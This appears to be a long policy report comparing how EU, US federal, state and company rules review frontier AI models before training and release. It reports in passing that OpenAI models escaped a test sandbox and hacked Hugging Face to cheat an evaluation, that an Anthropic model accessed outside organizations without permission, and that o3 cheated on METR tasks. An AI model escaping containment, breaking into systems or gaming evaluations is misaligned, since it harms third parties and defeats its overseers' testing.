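The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. The AI Office was to help companies comply during the first year, and models already on the market had until August 2027, EUbusiness reported. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine began on August 2, 2026. In the weeks before, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. The unit about to gain these powers had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts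 Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). When the code came out a year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler noted that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue chiede informazioni a 30 aziende settore dopo ondata di incidenti* reported that the requests went to about 30 companies. The unit has 36 people, little more than one for each company. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

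OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's incident involved a model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

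Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. An investigation on that basis would directly test the research exclusion, and legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covers such research.

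More than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed its incident, long enough for Abilene at full capacity to complete nine training runs the size of Grok 4's. A new office is bound to be slow with its first cases, and investigating an incident is a different task from reading a notice before training, but the same few dozen people would have to do both.

None of these reported steps concerned a late or missing notice under Article 52, and the reports do not include the number of notices the Commission has received. In 2026, lawmakers amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They appear not to have changed the notification rule. The Commission labeled new and amended passages in its consolidated text of July 27, 2026, and none are in Article 52.

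### Too weak or too burdensome

Critics who find the rule too weak can point out that it depends on companies reporting themselves. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Soares wrote that the Commission has also admitted that OpenAI never filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Reporting incidents is a separate duty from the two-week notification, but a planned training run is easier to hide than an attack on someone else's systems.

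The Commission can designate a model without a notice, and a whistleblower can now tell it about a secret run. The maximum fine for a violation is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with sales of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, more than the crude estimate for a month of idle chips at Abilene. This is a far stronger deterrent than the possible fines for xAI's turbines. But the fine is for failing to notify or breaching other duties, and a company that notifies on time and then trains a risky model has not broken the notification rule.

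Benifei thinks the powers are sufficient and wants the Commission to give the AI Office the political backing, money and experts to use them. More staff would help most with notices that arrive early, but could not give the office more lead time when a notice lawfully arrives near the end of training.

The argument that the rule is burdensome starts from its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that the threshold, which had covered a handful of models when the Act passed, could cover hundreds within a few years. Many of these models would be well behind the frontier, but their developers would still have to provide a framework, evaluations and a Model Report. The drafters proposed a higher threshold, criteria based on capability and a quick way to contest the presumption. Meta refused to sign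 the code, so it must show compliance by other means.

Most of this burden comes after the notice, which itself requires little more than a figure the company already has. The code also makes the later steps easier by letting companies reuse earlier assessments and letting smaller ones write shorter reports. It treats information about future plans as subject to change, so an early notice does not commit a company to a training run. The stronger complaint is that hundreds of notices about ordinary models, some with arguments for an exemption, would take the AI Office's staff away from the few that matter most.

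The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says the threshold is under review. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would reduce the number of notices, but it would also exempt the frontier models below that figure from the presumption. A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem for finished models, but a notice before pretraining would still have to rely on planned compute or the company's forecast of the model's capabilities.

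## United States rules: from reporting training runs to testing before release

For a little over a year, the US government worked on a rule that would have required companies to report planned training runs and the computing clusters needed for them. It would have given regulators more advance notice than Europe's rule does. President Donald Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, before the rule was final. The federal arrangements that followed are voluntary and mostly concern finished models. California and New York have passed binding laws, but neither requires a company to report a training run before starting it.

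### Reports on runs and clusters

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected it from intruders, who held the trained models, and how the models had performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

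The order set thresholds to use until the department could write its own. Companies had to report a model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to report a cluster if its machines were in one data center, joined by fast connections, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. The cluster reports covered roughly those sites where a company could train a reportable model within a month. Colossus met the cluster threshold by September 2024.

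Officials could have compared the two kinds of report. If a company reported a large cluster but no training run, they could have asked what the cluster was for. But they had no power to stop a run, because Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey companies whose work matters to national defense, and officials can use a survey only to demand information.

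On September 11, 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version. Companies would notify the bureau every quarter, in the middle of April, July, October and January, of any run or cluster above the thresholds that they were working on or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer.

A company that planned a run at least six months ahead would have had to report it three to six months before it began. If it decided in February to start training on September 1, it would report the run in its April notice. If the bureau then sent questions within two weeks, the answers would arrive by the end of May, and officials would have three months to study them before training began. Under the European rule, the same company could lawfully argue about when it "knew" its plans and perhaps give notice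 after training had begun.

Under quarterly reporting, however, a company could finish a training run before it had to report it. With a site like today's Abilene, a company that decided on April 20 to start a run the size of Grok 4's on May 1 could finish by May 15 and not report it until July. Requiring companies to update their notices whenever plans changed would have prevented this but added paperwork. The total burden would have been small, because the bureau expected no more than 15 companies to be above the thresholds.

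Critics objected that Biden was stretching a law meant for wars and shortages to cover commercial software. Their objection concerned who may demand the information, and Congress could have settled it by passing a separate law requiring the reports. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never issued a final rule.

### Testing by agreement

Federal testing of AI models continued after the change of president. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The agreements are voluntary, and a bad test result does not block a release.

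In two early cases, government testers published results or found flaws after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024, and published their results four weeks later, on November 19. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker using them could have taken control of the agent's session about half the time. CAISI had early access to the system, but it found the flaws while attacking the released product.

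OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, so in this case the review was still mostly effective even though it came late. OpenAI could do this because the flaws were in software that it ran on its own machines and could change at once. A company has no comparable fix if its staff have already used a model for months, or if it has already published the model for anyone to download, when testers find that the model can help design a weapon.

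### The June 2026 order

In 2026 Trump partly moved away from his hands-off approach to AI. On June 2 he signed the order Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which deals mainly with models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it sets up a voluntary partnership between the government, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, to find and repair those weaknesses. The order encourages developers to give the government early access to their models, but expressly states that it is not intended to create a licensing system.

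Accounts of the timing differ. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) described government access for up to 30 days before a model's broader release. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) counted the 30 days back from when the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who get it early so that they can secure critical infrastructure. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, gives the same account as BGR. If they are right, the government gets the model first, then the partners, then the public, so officials may have more than 30 days with it before public release.

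The order's 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model two days before release still complies. An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days, and according to BGR some industry officials had pushed for 14. A longer period would help testers, who have to learn how a new model works before trying to break it. It would be much less useful to reviewers who want to influence training, because under all of these versions the review period starts only when the company has a model to hand over.

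The Washington Examiner reported that agencies had 60 days to begin carrying out the order, which put the deadline at the start of August. On September 9, a coalition asked Trump to publish the still-confidential framework for reviewing models. Its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also called for the government to develop the framework openly. While the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check which models it covers or whether a company that skipped the process was expected to take part.

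There is a reasonable case for keeping some details of the testing secret, because a detailed list of the attacks officials try would help people who want to carry them out. That doesn't justify withholding the definition of a covered model or the number of days officials had with each model.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes the terms as voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to guard against models entering systems they are not supposed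 to, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

Trump used the same occasion to support building data centers quickly despite local objections, The Straits Times reported. Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

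The Accord got its first deadlines two months later. On December 3 the White House said that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards those auditors should apply are due. Auditors can use that month to learn how a company works, but a company could also pick a firm whose idea of adequate controls it already knows and likes.

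An audit of controls could eventually do more for early review than another round of model tests. A model can be tested only once it exists, but an auditor could ask at any time who can approve a training run and what that person has to read first. Whether auditors will ask depends on the January standards. The deadlines announced so far are calendar dates that don't depend on when a company starts a training run or begins using a new model internally.

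Congress has not made any of this compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have barred companies from deploying the most powerful models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since outlined his own proposed law. In November 2026, the office of California Governor Gavin Newsom was still complaining that the federal government had failed to create "any form of meaningful AI oversight".

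### What California requires

California came close to regulating the start of training. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely before they began training any model that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the bill would also have put duties on compute providers and auditors. The owner of a large cluster would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

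A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's backers raised the revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns.

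A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it judges catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a model to pass a review before use, and the company both designs the review and decides whether the model passes.

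A developer must publish a report about a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model, so the public may get no time to react before deployment. A large developer's report includes summaries of its risk assessments and of any work by outside evaluators. The Act's definition of deployment covers making a model available to any third party for use. A company that gave a model to a bank under the June order, for the bank's own security work, might therefore have to publish the report then, before public release, though no court has tested this.

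A separate duty covers developers' internal use of their own models. According to the California Legislature's text, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers send them every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule." On the three-month schedule, a company that starts using a strong new model the day after filing could use it for three months before it had to send another summary.

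The office can read the summary and ask questions, but it cannot order the company to stop. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. By the crude estimate used earlier for idle chips at Abilene, a delay of an hour and a half would cost more than $1 million.

Developers must report critical safety incidents sooner, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. The most prominent case of the law's first year was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover it and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. The Act counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. It counts a model deceiving its developer to get around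 controls only if this shows a material increase in catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Breaking into another company's computers fits neither description very well.

SB 53 does not require a company to do anything before it starts a particular training run. A company that has published its framework can start its largest run yet at any time. A company that has never trained a frontier model becomes a frontier developer when it starts training one, so its first duties under the law begin that day.

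### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced much of the text with language from California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will apply to the same kind of company as California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, and will also require a framework, a report by the time of deployment, and summaries of the risks of internal use.

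The main difference in timing is how long developers have to report an incident, which CSIS noted will be 72 hours in New York and is usually 15 days in California. But New York's RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, who may be the only source of early warning about a training run that a company would rather not discuss. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Large developers must file a statement with the office that identifies them and their owners but doesn't describe what they plan to train.

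Illinois has passed a law of the same type. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. For a reviewer, this argument is half convincing. Exact tests written into state law would be out of date within a year, but in a duty to announce a training run and its size, only the threshold could go out of date.

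### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It warns that lawmakers who act before they understand the risks may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may act too late to prevent harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and the state gets some power to check their disclosures.

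After a year, many of the choices that will decide whether the Act works are still open. Ziosi and co-authors list which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports so the serious ones get attention. They want California to build more evaluation capacity, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They still consider the Act a critical first step. One co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to file them. Both finished their work on the study before moving, but readers may want to discount its favorable view of the Act a little.

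Verification under "trust but verify" looks weak so far. An official who receives a company's summary of its own assessment can spot contradictions and ask for more information, but cannot rerun the tests without the model. If the summary arrives three months into a model's internal use, even good questions come late. The evidence may still improve the next law, which is the study's main aim, but it helps less with decisions about the models that companies are training now.

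Newsom has already moved toward a stricter system. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI models, he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before. The results came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It should also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

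If lawmakers adopted the testing proposal as written, California would have the first American rule requiring outside review during training. The proposal is still only a recommendation, and because Newsom leaves office in January 2027, a new governor would have to sign the bill. California has started finding reviewers through two new laws, one that sets up a framework for independent verification organizations and another that creates a register of AI auditors. Training enough reviewers may take longer than passing the bill.

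### Frontier models below the threshold

All these laws use training compute to decide which models they cover, which the think tank Third Way describes as the most common legal method. In December 2026 Anthropic gave a reason to doubt that 10^26 operations is still the right threshold. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year used less, including some that had advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability.

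Whether such a model escapes a law depends on which stages of training the law counts. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a company can't stay under the threshold by dividing its training into stages. Biden's proposed rule also defined training to include the later stages. Anthropic appears to count similarly. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic researcher said on Twitter that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

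On that count, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not frontier models under California law, although some were among the best in the world. The company would not have to publish a report when releasing one of them, assess the risks of using it internally, or report an incident involving it. Anthropic does publish long safety reports about such models, and it is probably a frontier developer anyway. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, noted that Kaplan's wording does not rule out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, used more than 10^26 operations. The gap would matter more at a rival that kept every model below the threshold, since that company would not need a framework at all.

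Three uncertainties could change whether a model crosses the threshold. One is continued training. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then trains it further with another 5 × 10^25, the second model has used 1.2 × 10^26 by California's method. A company that counted only the new work would report less than half of that. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic both train some models this way, and it is unclear from Kaplan's statement, at least as others have quoted it, how Anthropic counts them.

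Another is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. SB 53 does not specify whether the compute that produced those outputs counts toward the smaller model. The European Commission's guidelines do count compute spent on making artificial training data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's lawmakers passed in June 2025 covered distilled models separately if the compute cost more than $5 million.

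The last is number format. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" and treats a fast 8-bit operation like a slower 16-bit one. Two companies could run identical clusters for two months, and one would record 8 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit format while the other recorded 1.6 × 10^26 in 8-bit, so only the second would have trained a frontier model under the law. This was one of the main corrections Nesov made when he tried to explain why his estimate for an earlier Claude model had been too high.

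The European threshold of 10^25 would still cover any of these models that used more than a tenth of the American figure. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The first review is due by January 1, 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's article. A lower California threshold would cover the missing models again for a while, along with many ordinary ones, as in Europe. If algorithms keep improving at this rate, the legislature would have to lower it again.

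### Why large sites are not enough

Biden's order, like many proposals for international agreements, depended on the idea that dangerous training needs a large cluster and that large clusters are hard to hide. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such proposals and cited Plan A, under which researchers could safely publish their advances because someone would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough for dangerous training, that reasoning fails sooner than its supporters expected.

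The next table shows how small they could be. It uses the chip speed and utilization from the earlier formula for the length of a run, and Colossus 1's 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 3 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | 9 days |
| 25,000 | 35 MW | 116 days | 35 days |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 289 days | 87 days |

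Only the first of these clusters would have met the reporting threshold in Biden's order. The second could reach 10^26 operations in under four months using about 33 megawatts, as much power as many ordinary commercial data centers use. It has 1/640 of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimated the world had at the end of 2025. Someone who monitored only the largest sites would have no reason to look at it.

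Site monitoring can still be useful. Nesov replied to backslashN that what matters is how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, and offered a rough guess for one strong model, Fable 5.0. If it took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and newer methods make training about three times as efficient, an equally strong model would still take about 10^26, and a better one would take more. A group with 10,000 chips would then need most of a year to match a model that the leading companies had already surpassed.

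The final run is also only part of the work. Companies find better algorithms by running many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The leading companies probably need their large sites for these experiments, even if each finished model takes a modest share of the computing power. But the methods can leave a company much more easily than the chips, in a published paper or with a researcher who changes jobs. Another commenter on the same page, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that a pause in AI development therefore could not last as long.

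A leading company could also train a model using fewer than 10^26 operations on a small part of a publicly known site. Watching the site would not reveal that run, and a requirement to report plans, like the one in Biden's order, would cover it only if the threshold were lower.

### When each rule applies

The table includes SB 1047 and the rules under Biden's order because they are the only American measures here that covered the start of training. A dash means the measure requires or promises nothing at that moment.

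| Measure | Construction | Start of training | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order and 2024 proposed rule (revoked; never final) | Report large clusters, planned or existing | Report runs planned within six months | — | — |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | — | Safety protocol and means of shutdown | Risk assessment before use | Risk assessment before release |
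| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | — | — | — | Government tests before and after |
| June 2026 order (voluntary) | — | — | — | Government access up to 30 days before other partners |
| White House Accord (voluntary; calendar deadlines only) | — | — | — | — |
| SB 53, California (in force) | — | — | Risk summaries, normally every three months | Public report by the day of deployment |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | — | — | Risk summaries, as in California | Public report by the day of deployment |

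## Review inside the companies: shorter tests at OpenAI and a postponed training run at Anthropic

California's SB 53 makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they write those frameworks themselves. No American or European law now in force requires anyone's approval before pretraining. A review can therefore delay a training run only if the company lets it. OpenAI has faced complaints that it rushes its tests. Anthropic recently postponed a training run for safety reasons, though apparently no rule required it to.

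### How an internal gate works

The companies' frameworks share a basic design. Each company picks a few dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a level for each above which a model needs stronger safeguards. Its safety staff test a model and report how close it comes to those levels. If the model reaches one, they also report on the safeguards. A committee reads the reports, and senior executives decide whether to take the next step, usually release.

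Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level, but it can continue training the model without them.

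The level above, Critical, also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development if it had not yet worked out what those should be. The requirement applies once a model is forecast to reach Critical, so in principle it could apply before pretraining. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical model and expected to revise the framework before it had one.

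Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, review starts with a trained model. Staff run early-warning tests, and if the model reaches a critical capability level, they write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body reviews the safety case before general release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use.

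Under version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model needed better security than the company had, Anthropic was supposed to monitor later models during pretraining and pause training of any that became as capable. Version 3.0 replaced those rules in 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described flexibility as the new version's basic design principle and pointed out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. He also thought the switch from the previous version had broken promises people relied on.

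Anthropic now relies heavily on periodic reports in which it argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company reviews a model before internal deployment. This review happens before release but after pretraining. None of the three frameworks requires approval for an ordinary pretraining run, and only OpenAI's has a written rule that might stop an exceptional one.

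### Days where testers once had months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some of those testing o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Critics also complained that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model than the one it released.

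OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as the released ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published a few days later, distinguishes automated tests, which staff can run often, from slower "deep dives" by human experts.

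The reply is partly convincing. If a computer can ask a model the same thousand questions in a day that once took a team a month, nothing is lost by finishing early. Six months is also a long period to compare against, because the people testing GPT-4 had to invent many of their methods as they went. But an automated test checks only for what its designers thought of. It would miss the kind of capability that experts found after two months of trying things out, at least until somebody had found it once and written a test for it.

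METR's reports from 2025 give a more mixed picture than the Financial Times did. METR had access to an early version of GPT-4.5 for a week before its release in February, to o3 and the smaller o4-mini for about three weeks before their release in April, and to GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release in August. Both accounts can be true, because the Financial Times wrote that some testers got less than a week with o3. METR still said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time, and it expected that more effort would have drawn better performance out of the model. Even so, in those three weeks METR caught o3 cheating on 1% to 2% of its attempts at METR's tasks.

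### Two weeks for a model in 2026

METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic introduced at the start of September 2026, and could see the model's reasoning. That is two calendar weeks, about as long as the Abilene site would take at full capacity to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

METR used the access for only a few tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

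The time was even shorter in a case earlier that year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 12 days after the evaluation group Apollo Research received a first version, according to the model's system card.

| Model | Release | Time outside testers had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months, according to the Financial Times' sources |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | One week (METR) |
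| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | About three weeks (METR); less than a week for some others |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About four weeks (METR) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 days (Apollo Research) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 10 business days (METR) |

Testing time fell sharply between 2023 and early 2025. Since then, these outside testers have had between one and four weeks, with no clear trend. Both figures for 2026 are from Anthropic, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI now gives testers more or less time. METR did evaluate an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its deployment in 2026, according to METR's June progress report.

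The number of days of access is also a crude measure of how thorough a test is. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not find the limit. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would take more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

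Some of that time need not be added to the company's schedule. METR said it would have to develop more hard tasks to find a limit by testing alone, and it can do that before the next model exists. If an evaluator spends three months building tasks and two weeks running them, it needs the model only for those two weeks. For the rest, it needs money, staff and some idea of what the next model will be like.

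### A training run moved to January

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next generation of models in November 2026. On November 30, Amodei announced that it would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic would use the time to improve the next model's alignment (how well its behavior fits what its developers intend) and to better protect its weights (the numbers it learns in training), according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model.

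Security is a good reason to delay pretraining in particular, because the copies saved during a run can be stolen long before the model is finished. Alignment is a less direct reason, because much of the work on a model's behavior comes in the later stages of training. Six extra weeks might still help if researchers use them to prepare methods or training data for those stages.

Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. By contrast, the pause Anthropic had disclosed three months earlier came after its models took unauthorized actions during tests. The company stopped using higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized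 actions* (2026). Anthropic was the second leading company to pause some work on its models, after OpenAI, Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

During the summer pause, Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly its own, because the incidents had happened in such tests. This was probably sensible, but for a while it left the company knowing less about the cybersecurity abilities that had caused the incidents. A delay before pretraining avoids that problem because reviewers can keep testing existing models while they wait.

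Amodei announced two other changes along with the delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Some launches slipped because the improved classifiers were late, which is a clear example of a gate at release.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company was also moving staff. It had already shifted dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that build its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quoted Amodei's general reason for the delay, which was to hold the company to a "higher standard of safety." The transfers may matter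 more than the delay, because Anthropic could make up six weeks by training on more chips but would find it harder to make up for 100 of its best engineers working on something else.

### What the company and its critics say

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented these steps as part of a "Race to the Top". He argued that if one company shows a careful practice is possible, its rivals will copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He said he had seen this in hiring, when candidates who chose Anthropic told the companies they turned down which practice had drawn them to it. He still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

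Anthropic had many critics before the announcement. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in the preceding months, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to letting AI models build their own successors. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. To people who hold these views, a six-week delay only postpones a model that Anthropic still plans to build.

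In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its stated mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list along with a long reply from Amodei. Two of the items concern internal safety checks. Calvin wrote that version 3 of the scaling policy had abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. He also wrote that the company's "frontier compliance framework", a second and weaker document, had no binding provisions on internal deployment.

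Amodei conceded some of the other points but defended these two changes as necessary for flexibility. The November delay fits his defense, because Anthropic used its flexibility to be stricter than its rules required. It also fits Calvin's criticism, because the same flexibility lets a company start a run without having to explain why it thinks the run is safe.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders learned of the delay only after it had begun, and they have little evidence of the original date besides Amodei's statement. The two dates he gave are consistent, but a six-week delay that ends in January must have started on November 20 or later. If pretraining was due earlier that month, the delay is longer than six weeks.

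Satellite pictures would not show whether Anthropic has postponed the run, because the chips reserved for it will probably be busy with other work. An outsider also can't easily tell whether the company is still training an older model while the new one is on hold. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but the news reports of the announcement mention no test for whether that progress is enough.

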